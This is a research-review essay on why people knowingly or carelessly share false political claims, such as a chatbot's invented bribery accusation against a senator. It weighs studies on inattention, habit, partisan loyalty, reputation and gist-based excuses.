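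For every 100 false headlines the control group shares, an equally large group that rates accuracy first shares about 49. The researchers attribute the difference of 51 to inattention and divide the remaining 49 by the accuracy rating the sharer had just given.

| Explanation | What the researchers counted | Share of false sharing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Shares that disappear when people rate accuracy first | 51.2% | 38.4–62.0% |
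| Confusion | Remaining shares of headlines that the sharer rated accurate | 33.1% | 25.1–42.4% |
| Preference | Remaining shares of headlines that the sharer rated inaccurate | 15.8% | 11.1–21.5% |

Only the 15.8 percent covers people who shared something they had just judged inaccurate. In the confusion part, people shared what they had called accurate. The inattention part is a difference between two groups, and nobody in the control group said anything about accuracy. The experiment shows only that people who had to think about accuracy shared less, and it can't identify anyone who forgot to think about it.

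The researchers thought of this division after running the experiment, which they had planned as another test of discernment. It gave nearly the same percentages in both of their samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The larger problem is that people who would knowingly share a false headline may not want to tell a researcher so right after answering the accuracy question and calling the headline false. If they hold back for that reason, the calculation counts them as inattentive, even though they knew the headline was false.

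Suppose that 30 of the control group's 100 false shares are knowing, and that being asked about accuracy embarrasses half of those people into saying they wouldn't share. The experiment would then find 15 knowing shares, close to the published figure, and would wrongly attribute the other 15 to inattention. The data don't rule this out. This objection applies less to the prompt experiments, because participants rated an unrelated headline and never had to contradict themselves. One of them used the same 24 headlines, and its prompt reduced willingness to share the false ones by about a fifth, whereas rating every headline cut false sharing by half. The comparison is rough because the two experiments scored the answers differently. The extra reduction could come from fuller attention, embarrassment or both.

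This experiment also merged four accuracy ratings into two, which hides doubt in both of the other parts. It counted people as confused if they shared a headline they had hesitantly rated "somewhat accurate", even though they suspected it was false. It counted people as preferring falsehood if they shared one they had rated "not very accurate", even though they may have thought it had a fair chance of being true. It would probably have counted Dana, at one in five, the same way, which would misdescribe her.

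### What thinking about sharing does to judgement

The inattention account described so far assumes that the hurried Dana still doubts the statement but isn't thinking about that doubt. Epstein and colleagues found that people were worse at judging headlines after a question about sharing, which suggests that thinking about sharing can also impair the judgement itself.

People judged accuracy less well when they considered sharing headlines, although expecting to share something might have made them examine it more carefully, to avoid passing on a mistake. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the evidence pointed to "more generalized distraction" as the explanation, and was against the idea that people who had said they would share a headline then called it accurate so as not to look careless. Reyna (2023) wrote in *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, that focusing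 on accuracy "helps people recognize what they already know".

Rand's point is about people who adjust their accuracy ratings to match what they have said about sharing. It doesn't answer the objection that people adjust their sharing to match an accuracy rating, which is the order that matters for the 51.2 percent. The sharing question also distracted Republicans more than Democrats when they judged headlines about COVID-19, but there was no such difference for political headlines. Rand said the team had no real explanation.

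If the same thing happens with chatbot screenshots, Dana may estimate one in five only when she considers the bribe calmly. Her estimate might be higher when she is about to repost. A survey that asks about her doubts afterwards would then overstate how much she doubted at the time.

### Habit and platform rewards

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, agree that people often share without thinking, but blame the way platforms train them. Likes and comments reward people for posts that attract attention. After many repetitions, the layout of a post with a share button beneath it is enough to trigger sharing, whatever the post is about. The researchers measured habit across four studies with 2,476 Facebook users by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking".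 The 15 percent with the strongest habits did 30 to 40 percent of the false sharing. Part of that imbalance is to be expected, because people who share often will share more of everything, including falsehoods.

Inattention and habit should affect political sharing differently. If Dana is merely hurried, she still notices which side a post helps, so she should repost what flatters her party and scroll past the rest. But if she shares out of habit, she is reacting to the layout and should often repost a screenshot that accuses her own side's senator too. Ceylan and colleagues tested this with accurate headlines that had a liberal or conservative slant. They estimated that people with strong habits shared 45 percent of the headlines that suited their politics and 16 percent of those that did not, compared with 21 and 3 percent for people with weak habits.

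Ceylan and colleagues conclude that habitual sharers are less partisan, based on the ratio of favourable to unfavourable material people shared. People with strong sharing habits shared 45% of the material that favoured their side and 16% of the material that hurt it, a ratio of about three to one. For people with weak habits, the figures were 21% and 3%, a ratio of seven to one. Measured by subtraction, however, habitual sharers are more partisan, with a gap of 29 percentage points compared with 18. They do share more material that hurts their own side than people with weak habits do, as the habit account predicts. But they still favour their own side heavily, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

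The two accounts also differ on reminders about accuracy, which should have little effect on people who share automatically. In another of the studies, 839 people rated the accuracy of all 16 headlines either before or after deciding which to share. Rating accuracy first lowered the sharing of false headlines from 13 to 9 percent overall. But Ceylan and colleagues reported that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharing.

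*Report #12* (2025) from Transparent Replications, a project that checks published psychology studies, found that the data don't support that conclusion. It found no sign that the accuracy ratings worked differently for people with strong and weak habits, so they may have helped both groups. It also found that most of the published percentages came from a statistical model instead of a direct count, and that for strongly habitual sharers they differed from the actual figures by 15 to 24 points. The "weak habit" group was defined by a score lower than anyone could get. Ceylan and colleagues replied that the results hold at the lowest possible score and that they have replicated them many times. Transparent Replications examined only this study closely but saw many of the same problems in two of the others, including the one on politics, so all these percentages may be unreliable.

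The Twitter experiment counts against a strong version of the habit account. The accuracy message improved only reposting without comment, which looks like the most automatic kind of sharing. But the researchers didn't measure habits, and they followed users for only a day. An unexpected message might interrupt a habit only until users see their usual screen again.

The evidence on rewards gives Ceylan and colleagues more support. In their last study, some of the 601 participants earned points over 80 trials for sharing true headlines and for not sharing false ones. After the points stopped, they shared 66 percent of new true headlines, compared with 40 percent among people who had never earned points. Both groups shared 24 percent of the false ones, so the training improved discernment entirely by increasing the sharing of true news. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms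 to halt the spread* reports six experiments, with 951 participants, in which people also became more discerning when social rewards and punishments depended on truth. Because discernment can rise without any fall in false sharing, a platform that adopted such rewards might still see just as many false accusations against the senator.

### What inattention predicts for chatbot statements

If the inattention account applies to chatbot statements as it does to headlines, most people who share a false one about a politician would suspect it was false if they thought about it, but they don't think about it before sharing. Asking them to judge the accuracy of something unrelated should then make them less willing to share false statements that flatter their side, without affecting their willingness to share true ones. The drop should be largest for the accusations people find least believable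 on reflection, and larger for one-tap reposts than for posts with a caption. Researchers could test this by replacing the headlines in the accuracy-prompt experiments with chatbot screenshots. The prompt should have little effect on people who, like Dana in the original story, are already aware of their doubt when they post.

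## The view that loyalty to a side outweighs accuracy

According to the identity account, people who knowingly post a statement they doubt do so out of loyalty, because they care more about their side than about whether the statement is true. The psychologists Van Bavel and Pereira proposed a model of this kind in *The partisan brain* (2018). Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, including Van Bavel, summarise the idea in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement on misinformation, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), writing that people who value their identity more than accuracy may believe and spread falsehoods.

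Sharing a story about an opponent's misdeeds can get allies to act, an effect the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen emphasises. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, give the example of a headline announcing that Nancy Pelosi is in custody over tax evasion, which Republicans could use to rally one another against Democrats. Sharing can also show membership of a side. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* compares false statements to long hair, which came to mark a side in a social conflict although it had nothing to do with the dispute. Some theorists think falsehoods signal membership especially well, because anyone might repeat a true story but only a committed partisan would risk looking foolish by repeating a dubious one.

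All of these benefits count toward S in the sharing rule. If Dana's S rises from 3 to 5, the sum becomes 5 + 0.8 − 4 = 1.8, and she posts the screenshot despite her doubt. She would post it even if she were certain the chatbot had invented the bribe, because 5 − 4 is still above zero.

The evidence for this view concerns headlines, links to news sites and conspiracy theories, so extending it to chatbot statements is an inference. The hostile replies in which users called on Grok under Portuguese politicians' posts are consistent with this view, but nobody asked those users what they believed.

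### Dislike of opponents and moral conviction

In *Partisan polarization is the primary psychological motivation behind political fake news sharing on Twitter* (2021), Osmundsen and colleagues compared people's survey answers with what they had posted. The polling company YouGov invited about 27,000 American Twitter users, of whom 2,337 ended up in the sample. The researchers checked the links these people had posted against a list of 608 sites known to have published false stories. According to van der Linden and colleagues' summary of the results, negative feelings towards the other party seemed to drive sharing more than warm feelings towards one's own. Dana's screenshot, which attacks a senator without praising anyone, fits that pattern.

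These are correlations, and a link to a listed site may lead to a true story. People who detest the other party may also believe worse things about it, and so could share false stories they think are true.

Strong moral feelings about an issue also seem to increase partisan sharing. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* (Marie, Altay and Strickland, 2023) reports 12 online experiments with 6,989 Americans on gun control, abortion, racial equality, gender equality and immigration. Participants said they were more willing to share news stories that supported their position than stories that undermined it, whether the stories were true or fake. This preference was usually stronger on issues they considered "of absolute moral importance".

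In one of these experiments, 396 people saw eight fake stories that pretest participants had rated between "somewhat inaccurate" and "somewhat accurate". Participants were more willing to share stories that suited their position, by 0.44 standard deviations. This preference was much weaker for two stories about abortion. One claimed that Bernie Sanders wanted to allow abortions up to seven months, and the other that Mike Pence had said, off the record, that allowing abortion for rape victims would encourage women to invent rapes. Without those two stories, the preference rose to 0.60 standard deviations, and moral importance clearly strengthened it. With all eight stories, the effect of moral importance was too small to distinguish from zero.

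These two stories are the most like Dana's screenshot because each makes a damaging claim about a named politician. Two stories are too few to show that partisans are more careful with such claims. Still, Marie and colleagues left both stories out of some later experiments to use the items that showed the strongest partisan sharing, so those results may overstate how readily people share personal accusations.

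Pretus and colleagues (2023) studied especially committed partisans in *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation and resistance to fact-checking*. According to van der Linden and colleagues, accuracy prompts had no effect on their sample of American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters, as the sharing rule predicts for people with a high S. But some measures still work on partisans. *The Misleading count* tested an intervention that drew on group identity, and it worked better on polarising issues such as immigration, where the researchers had expected it to work less well.

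### Sharing in front of allies

If people share to help or impress their side, what they share should depend on their audience. Marie and Petersen first looked for this effect in data that Osmundsen and colleagues had collected, using the 1,308 users who had described their followers' politics. About 77 percent of them had shared no links from the political news sites on the researchers' lists. The researchers' statistical model predicted that a user would share about 8 links to reliable sites on their own side if their followers were mostly opponents, and about 48 if their followers were mostly allies. For reliable sites on the other side, the prediction was about 11 links with mostly opponents as followers and one with mostly allies.

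For unreliable sites, a friendlier audience was associated with more sharing in some analyses and less in others, depending on which list of false-news sites the researchers used and how they modelled the counts. Links to such sites were also about 43 times rarer than links to reliable ones, so there was little data to analyse. Sharing may also shape the audience rather than the reverse, because people who post partisan news attract partisan followers.

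Marie and Petersen ran two experiments. In the first, 1,735 Americans imagined belonging to a Facebook hobby group whose members were either strong Democrats or strong Republicans. The second experiment, with 1,637 people, added a politically mixed group. Participants said whether they would ever share each of 16 partisan stories in their group. On average, they were 12 percentage points more likely to share a story that favored their side with allies than with opponents, but the difference varied with the kind of story.

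| Congruent story | Extra sharing with allies, compared with opponents |
|---|---|
| True, not hostile | 17 points |
| True, hostile to the other side | 13 points |
| False, not hostile | 10 points |
| False, hostile to the other side | 6 points |

A friendly audience made people more willing to share falsehoods, as the identity account predicts. But the last row shows the smallest difference, and it should show the largest if people shared falsehoods mainly to attack opponents in front of friends. The four kinds of story differed less in the first experiment. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect of the audience by giving participants a hint to follow. In the first experiment, participants read that group members were mean to dissenters and praised those who agreed, and that if participants posted the right things, "you know for sure that they will like you".

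In the second experiment, participants also rated possible reasons for sharing each story. The reasons they agreed with most were that the story was true, that it affirmed their moral convictions and that the group could help to check it. They tended to disagree that they wanted to be liked or to mobilise the group, though being liked became a more important reason when the group consisted of allies. People may be unaware of that motive or reluctant to admit it, so these answers can't establish how much it matters.

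### Paying people to be accurate or popular

Another way to test the identity account is to reward people for being right. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers asked participants to judge the accuracy of true and false political headlines, and offered some of them up to a dollar for correct answers. The money should have made partisans more even-handed if loyalty was keeping them from giving answers they could recognise as true, but it should have made no difference if they simply knew different things.

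The first experiment had 462 participants and 16 headlines, half favourable to each party. Without payment, people accepted 1.91 more headlines that favoured their own side than headlines that favoured the other. Payment reduced the difference by 31 percent, to 1.31. Almost all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants accepted 38 percent of these without payment and 52 percent with it.

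Paying people for accuracy made no detectable difference to how many of their own side's false headlines they accepted. Partisans evidently recognised some of the other side's true news but denied it when they weren't paid to be accurate. Dana's case requires private doubt about one's own side's false news, and there was no similar sign of that. In the first experiment, payment made people slightly more discerning about what they said they would share, but their discernment didn't change in the next two.

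In the second experiment, some of the 998 participants were paid to pick out headlines that members of their own party would like. This task made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although the group paid only for this task did not differ clearly from the unpaid group. The task also made people about a fifth of a standard deviation more willing to share headlines that favoured their side, whether true or false. A platform that displays likes prompts its users to make much the same judgement every time they post.

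### The dispute over reputation

Many versions of the identity account assume that allies reward people for sharing flattering claims, whether or not they are true. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, tested whether allies also punish people for not sharing, by tracking 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Users who did not share the false news that others in their group shared had less contact with them afterwards. The Jerusalem Post quotes Lawson as saying that people feel pressure to join in "even if you don't know whether it's false or true".

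The sharing rule does not include a penalty for staying silent. Dana's sum in the base case is −0.2, so if she expected a penalty of 0.5 for silence, she would post without any increase in S. But the Twitter data can't show that silence caused the loss of contact, because people who are drifting away from a group may stop sharing its stories first. PsyPost (2023) reports that Lawson and colleagues also left open whether people under this pressure knowingly share falsehoods or come to believe them.

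*Beyond belief* (Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer, 2023) provides stronger evidence on whether people know that what they share is inaccurate. It reports a pilot study and three experiments with 4,128 people in total. Participants expected most conspiracy theories to attract more likes and reactions than factual news, and they were more willing to share the theories when they expected a large enough difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Motives for Sharing Conspiracy Theories*, reports that people knew the factual news was more accurate. On this evidence, people will give up some accuracy to get attention.

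Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth online*. In three surveys, 3,038 participants rated a total of 588 real headlines for accuracy and for how well they suited the participant's party. They also said how sharing each headline would affect their reputation among people they knew. They expected sharing to help their reputation more when they thought a headline was accurate, and more when it favoured their party. Accuracy increased the expected benefit at least as much for favourable headlines as for unfavourable ones, so people expected the most approval for headlines that were both flattering and accurate. Strongly committed partisans showed the same pattern when the researchers used participants' own accuracy ratings.

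Ghezae and colleagues also separately analyzed the 637 participants who said they would probably share more than half of the false headlines they saw. These participants, too, expected more approval for headlines they believed were accurate. But a headline's actual accuracy had no detectable relation to the approval they expected, presumably because they were poor at telling true headlines from false ones.

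The findings are compatible because they compare different choices. Suppose Dana's friends would give her these amounts of approval:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters their side | 10 | 6 |
| Doesn't flatter their side | 5 | 2 |

In this invented table, truth always earns more than falsehood, as Ghezae and colleagues found people expect. But when Dana comes across the screenshot, she may have no equally damaging true story to post instead. She can then post the screenshot, which earns 6 points if it is false, or post nothing and earn 0. The falsehood lowers her score by 4 points, but she still comes out ahead because her friends reward the flattery. Ghezae and colleagues accept that reputation may contribute to the sharing of false stories, but they reject the idea that it makes people prefer falsehood to truth or ignore the difference.

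Their comparison also holds flattery constant, whereas in ordinary political argument it varies. Someone who invents an accusation can make it as damaging as he likes, while someone who reports the senator's conduct is limited to what she did. If the worst true story is that she missed some committee meetings, a false accusation of bribery may win more approval, even though a true one would win more still.

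The studies also measured different rewards. Ren and colleagues looked at engagement, which includes reactions of any kind, whereas Ghezae and colleagues asked about reputation. A shocking claim can attract many comments from people who think less of the person who posted it.

Evidence from Twitter is less clear than evidence from the surveys. Ghezae and colleagues analysed more than 26,000 tweets that shared the same headlines, measuring approval by the number of likes per retweet. True headlines earned somewhat more approval than false ones, especially when they favoured the user's party, but favouring the party did not by itself earn more approval. This may be partly because the measure ignores the reward of reaching a large audience, giving a tweet with 100 likes and 100 retweets the same score as one with ten of each. Still, the evidence that allies reward flattery comes mostly from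 what people expect or imagine.

People may share news to look competent or to signal their worldview, and one person can have both motives. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) models these motives and finds that, under certain conditions, either can make false news spread more than factual news, although they lead to different patterns of sharing. A high rate of false sharing is therefore not enough to tell which motive was behind it.

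Partisan sharing does not depend entirely on getting credit for it. In one of their experiments with fake stories, Marie and colleagues asked 806 Americans to imagine posting from either a personal or an anonymous account. Overall, the type of account made no difference to how much people would share or how strongly they favoured their own side. Among Republicans, using a personal account slightly reduced the preference for stories that suited their side, so being identifiable seems to have restrained them, if it had any effect. These results fit a desire to damage a political opponent, which people can do anonymously, better than a desire to be admired.

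### Loyalty can also change belief

The main weakness of the identity account in explaining Dana's behaviour is that loyalty also affects what people believe. In the model that van der Linden and colleagues use, partisanship can affect sharing in three ways: it can expose people to more false claims, make those claims more believable, or make people willing to share them without believing them. Only the third describes someone who shares a claim despite doubting it, but all three produce more posts that favour one side.

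Loyalty's effect on S is easy to confuse with its effect on belief, because either can lead Dana to post the same screenshot. Raising S from 3 to 5 brought her sum to 1.8. If loyalty left S at 3 but raised her estimate that the senator took the bribe from 0.2 to 0.7, the sum would be 3 + 2.8 − 4, which is also 1.8. She would still post the screenshot, but she would no longer doubt it.

There is good evidence that partisanship affects belief in this way. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which Americans more readily believed false stories about the party they opposed than about their own. In Ireland, people were more likely to "remember" an invented scandal if it embarrassed the other side. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, when a story suited a participant's party, accuracy ratings rose about half as much as sharing did. If every additional believer also became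 a sharer, belief could account for roughly half of the partisan effect on sharing. The rest could reflect loyalty, inattention or something else.

The consensus statement favours the partisan explanation, but its evidence has the same problem. It cites Borukhson and colleagues (2022) as finding that partisan-motivated thinking is the best single model of misinformation sharing. That paper's title, however, is about when an individual *accepts* misinformation, which is a question of belief. Van Bavel also helped to write the statement and to develop the theory, so the statement isn't an independent assessment of it.

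Marie and Petersen are more cautious about their own results because they did not measure whether participants believed the stories, so they can't say who shared a falsehood knowingly. They assume by default that people who share false news think it is true, or at least plausible enough. Surveys on conspiracy theories in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany, France, Britain and the United States also suggest this. People who said they would engage with such theories mostly gave conviction as their reason, ahead of entertainment or provoking a reaction.

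Dana's uncle may dislike the senator's party as much as Dana does and post the same screenshot to the same friends, but he believes every word about the senator, while Dana doubts it. Without a test that holds belief constant, a researcher who had their posts and their feelings about each party would attribute both posts to loyalty.

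## The view that a false statement can be worth sharing for its larger point

Suppose a friend tells Dana that the chatbot probably invented the bribe, and she replies, "Maybe, but everyone knows she's for sale." Some psychologists and sociologists think this kind of defense is common. They think people who know a statement is literally false may still find it acceptable to pass on because they agree with its larger point.

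The larger point is the statement's gist. "The senator took $40,000 from a building firm" is a specific claim that bank records might settle. Its gist is that the senator does favours for money, which is too vague for any record to refute. Dana may have believed that for years, so she can doubt the bribe and still think the senator is corrupt.

The research behind this view used headlines, politicians' remarks and everyday lies, not chatbot statements. Much of it measured how wrong people think it is to tell or publish a falsehood, which differs from how willing they are to share one.

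### Imagining that a falsehood is true

In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), the psychologist Daniel Effron showed 2,783 Americans political claims that were false, and told them so. One was that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's. Some participants considered how the claim could have been true, for instance if the weather had been better. This made them judge the falsehood less unethical to tell, mainly when it suited their politics.

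In *It Might Become True* (2022), Helgason and Effron ran six studies with 3,607 participants, randomly assigning some to imagine how a falsehood might come true later. In one study, MBA students judged a friend who claims a skill on his CV that he doesn't have. Some first considered that he might soon take a course in it. Other studies used false claims about consumer products and disputed political issues.

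People who had imagined a future in which the falsehood came true judged it less unethical to tell, especially if they tended to believe it might come true. They were also more inclined to share it on social media. London Business School reports that asking participants to think carefully before judging did not weaken the effect.

Helgason and Effron think that imagining a falsehood coming true makes its gist seem truer, and that this makes the falsehood seem less unethical. Their data fit that sequence. But they randomly assigned only whether people imagined this, so the data can't rule out that people who already felt lenient towards the falsehood were more willing to say its gist was true.

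Dana could use either kind of thought. She might tell herself that the senator would have taken the money if the firm had offered it, or that the senator will take a bribe sooner or later. Neither thought is evidence that the senator took this bribe, and a fact-checker can't disprove either one.

### Seeing the same falsehood again

A popular screenshot may reach Dana several times before she posts it. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) tested whether repetition makes a falsehood seem more acceptable to spread. They used 12 false headlines about American politics that had circulated online. Participants first saw six of them, either once or four times, and later rated all 12 from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning stronger moral condemnation.

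| Experiment | Participants | Times seen before | Told the headlines were false | Condemnation, seen before | Condemnation, new | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 4 | Yes | 66.4 | 70.4 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 796 | 1 | Yes | 75.7 | 77.1 | −0.15 |
| 3, quick judgement | 761 in both groups | 4 | Yes | 65.4 | 68.2 | −0.21 |
| 3, careful judgement | (as above) | 4 | Yes | 70.1 | 71.6 | −0.11 |
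| 4 | 296 | 4 | No | 52.8 | 57.4 | −0.28 |

The effect sizes, given in standard deviations, are all small. Belief doesn't seem to explain the effects where participants knew the headlines were false. In the first experiment, people rated repeated and new headlines as almost equally inaccurate, at 1.45 and 1.43 on a four-point scale.

The evidence that repetition increases sharing is weaker. In the first experiment, willingness to share rose from 1.49 for new headlines to 1.62 for repeated ones on a seven-point scale, but the third experiment found no reliable difference. In the fourth, participants had to choose four of the 12 headlines to show people in a later study, and they chose an average of 2.25 repeated headlines and 1.75 new ones. But nobody had told these participants that the headlines were false, and repetition had also raised their accuracy ratings from 24 to 29 out of 100, so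 they may have shared some of the repeated headlines because they believed them more.

Effron and Raj suspect that a familiar falsehood feels true even to people who know better, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, careful thought should weaken the effect. In the third experiment, the effect was about half as large among people who had to write down reasons before judging, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

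Repetition had the same effect whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics, so it would also make Dana more tolerant of a screenshot attacking her own party. In the sharing rule, repetition lowers C, the guilt or embarrassment she expects. Condemnation fell by about 6 percent in the first experiment. If Dana's C fell by the same proportion, from 4 to about 3.77, her sum would rise from −0.2 to 0.03, which is just enough for her to post the screenshot.

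### Voters who defend their politicians' falsehoods

In *When Truth Trumps Facts*, Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of moral permission among voters, using six online surveys during and after Trump's first term. Respondents read a politician's false statement, with a note that fact-checkers had found it false. In one survey, the statement was Trump's post that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" had joined a migrant caravan heading for the American border.

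According to Rice Business' *Flexible Morals*, respondents then said whether the statement was based on objective evidence or subjective impressions, and whether it was true. They also said whether it was more important for the statement to be based on evidence or "to send the right message about American priorities". The researchers used the answers to distinguish two ways of defending a falsehood. Supporters show factual flexibility when they treat the falsehood as fact, and moral flexibility when they defend it as not needing to be factual.

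Trump's supporters rated his false statements 5.2 out of 7 for truth on average, compared with 2.2 among other respondents. The two groups were much closer on whether the statements rested on evidence. Rice Business reports a supporter average of 3.65, 0.9 points above other respondents, while MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation* gives 3.96 and a difference of 1.15. In both accounts, supporters rated the statements well above the middle of the scale for truth, but not for evidence.

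Democrats did the same for their own politicians. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had made a highly misleading claim that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say her message mattered more than the evidence. One Biden voter defended Biden's false claim that COVID-19 vaccines stopped people from spreading the disease. The voter wrote that most people knew no vaccine could do that completely, but that Biden was encouraging Americans to do what was "morally correct and patriotic". Dana made the same kind of argument in her reply to her friend.

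Trump's claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election was an exception. In a 2021 survey, people who had voted for him in 2016 tended to say the claim rested on objective evidence. Many of them apparently thought it was literally true, so they didn't need a larger point to defend it.

The ratings for truth are harder to interpret than the answers about standards. Ethan Poskanzer, one of the researchers, says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facts ignored* that people called the caravan post true in the sense that they wanted stricter immigration policy. But someone might think that Trump had no evidence and guessed right. That person would rate the post low for evidence but high for truth because they believed its literal claim.

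Kim and colleagues acknowledge other limits, which Davis lists in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements*. Their samples did not represent the country, their way of measuring moral flexibility was new, and they studied only one kind of misinformation, in which politicians openly flout the facts.

The surveys also measured whether respondents approved of what politicians had said, not whether they would share it. A voter can excuse Trump's post and still be too embarrassed to repeat it. Poskanzer comes closest to addressing sharing when he says that people knew a statement had no basis in fact but thought "it should still be publicized".

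### Claims that would matter if they were true

A doubtful claim can also seem worth passing on because it would be important if true. Altay, de Araujo and Mercier call this quality "interestingness-if-true". *If This Account Is True, It Is Most Enormously Wonderful* (2022) reports three experiments in which 904 people rated true and fake news stories. Participants rated how accurate each story was, how interesting it would be if true and how likely they would be to share it.

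People were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate and stories they thought would be interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true, and that interest could partly offset their doubts. These findings are correlations, and the same people rated accuracy, interest and willingness to share, so rating a story's accuracy may have changed what they said about sharing it.

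Both routes can lead Dana to post, but they change different terms in the sharing rule. If she judges whether the gist is true rather than whether the bribe happened, p rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the sum becomes 3 + 2.8 − 4 = 1.8. If she still judges the bribe itself, p stays at 0.2, but the claim matters more if the senator is about to take over the committee that awards building contracts. A might then rise from 4 to 8, making the sum 3 + 1.6 − 4 = 0.6.

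A correction would affect the two routes differently. Suppose a reporter proves that nobody paid the senator anything, so the probability of the bribe falls to zero.

| Why Dana might share | Sum before the correction | Sum after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | −0.2 | −1 |
| She accepts the gist | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The claim would matter if true | 0.6 | −1 |

The correction stops Dana if she was sharing the claim in case it was true, but not if she was sharing it for the gist and still thinks the senator is corrupt. The table leaves out that a graver accusation is also more embarrassing to get wrong. If the senator's new job raised C from 4 to 5 as well as doubling A, the sum would be −0.4 and Dana would not share the claim even before the correction.

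### A reason or an excuse

Dana may also have posted the screenshot out of loyalty and thought of the larger point only when her friend objected. Kim and colleagues' surveys allow this reading, because respondents learned that a statement was false before they said what standard it should meet. A supporter in that position needs a defence, and it is easy to say that the message is important.

People also changed standards depending on who was speaking, which is suspicious but doesn't settle the matter. Someone who sincerely thinks a good message excuses a false statement will mostly excuse her own side, because she thinks the other side's messages are bad. But she could apply the same standard to opponents by criticising their message. Kim and colleagues found that people instead tended to judge opponents by the facts, which looks more like picking whichever standard helps their side.

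The imagination experiments are better evidence that a larger point can be a real cause of sharing. Helgason and Effron randomly chose whom to prompt with the thought before asking whether people would share the falsehood, so it can't have been an excuse for a decision already made. But partisans may seldom have the thought unprompted. An excuse can also cause sharing if it comes early enough. If Dana knows before posting that she can say "it's the kind of thing she'd do", she may expect less embarrassment. If C fell from 4 to 3.5, her sum would be 0.3.

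*Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines* (Effron, Qiu and Shulman, 2026) reports five experiments, with 2,509 people, that had participants list reasons why sharing each headline would be ethical or unethical. Listing reasons made people less willing to share fake news, even when it was labeled false. This suggests that they did not hold a settled view that a good message justifies a falsehood. If they had, listing reasons should have left them as willing to share as before.

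The reduction was also greater for headlines that suited the participant's politics, where a larger point should have been easiest to find. In one of the experiments, 861 Americans saw false headlines about COVID-19. Listing reasons lowered their willingness to share by 0.29 standard deviations for headlines that suited their side and 0.17 for those that suited the other side, according to the paper's supplement, *Supplemental Information for Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines*. Participants mistook a headline for a true one about a fifth of the time despite the labels, but the difference between the two kinds of headline remained after the researchers removed those answers.

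In London Business School's *Reflecting on ethics dampens desire to spread fake news*, Effron says that people deciding what to share "tend not to think carefully about ethics". Many of them may therefore have only a quick impression that the larger point justifies sharing, one that would change if they thought about it. But reflecting on ethics had modest effects, so some participants may have considered the ethics and concluded that sharing was fine.

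A more direct test would vary the larger point of the false statement while keeping the harm to the senator the same. Researchers could ask people who dislike her whether they think she is corrupt or merely lazy, then show each person a false chatbot statement that she took a bribe or one that she slept through an important vote. They would need to check beforehand that the two statements would hurt her equally. People who share for the larger point should be more willing to share a statement that matches their existing opinion of her. People who only want to hurt her, and who find a larger point afterwards, should be equally willing to share either one.

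### "It sounds like her"

If Dana shares for the gist, an accuracy reminder should do little to stop her from posting the chatbot's false accusation. She already doubts it and is posting the screenshot because it sounds like something the senator would do. She might even say the post is accurate if asked, just as Trump's supporters called his statements true after reading that fact-checkers had found them false. If asked specifically about the $40,000, she would say it was probably made up and post the screenshot anyway. She would be more likely to hold back if the chatbot had accused another senator from the same party, one she considers honest but wrong about everything.

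## How much false sharing is knowing

The rival explanations differ on how many people knowingly share false statements, and on whether loyalty keeps people sharing a statement that favors their side after they come to doubt it.

It is hard to test how much false sharing is knowing, because partisanship also affects what people believe and people who spread claims they think are false seldom admit it to researchers. The available studies used headlines, a policy claim and general questions about political information, so applying their results to chatbot statements is an inference.

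### A correction about nuclear power

Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan attitudes and the motivation behind the spread of misleading information*, separated partisanship's effect on belief from its effect on sharing by measuring belief and sharing intention before and after a correction. Their topic was nuclear power in South Korea, which the conservative People Power Party supports and the liberal Democratic Party wanted to phase out. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published two projections for 2050, one in which nuclear power's share rose from 10 to 12 percent and one in which it fell to 6 percent.

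In September 2022, 1,776 people each read one of two misleading statements, chosen at random. One mentioned only the rise and concluded that the phase-out went against the global trend. The other mentioned only the fall and concluded the opposite. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how true the statement was and how firmly they intended to share it. They then learned about the missing projection and gave both ratings again, with their earlier ones in view.

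| Participants | Belief before | Belief after | Sharing intention before | Sharing intention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement favours their party (453) | 64.5 | 56.7 | 53.1 | 51.0 |
| Independents (826) | 55.1 | 48.9 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Statement favours the other party (497) | 46.1 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

People whose party the statement favoured lowered their belief by more than independents did, but they had also believed it more to begin with. They lowered their belief by 3.1 points less than independents who had started from the same level (p = 0.018). The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.7 points, so partisanship hindered the correction, though perhaps only slightly.

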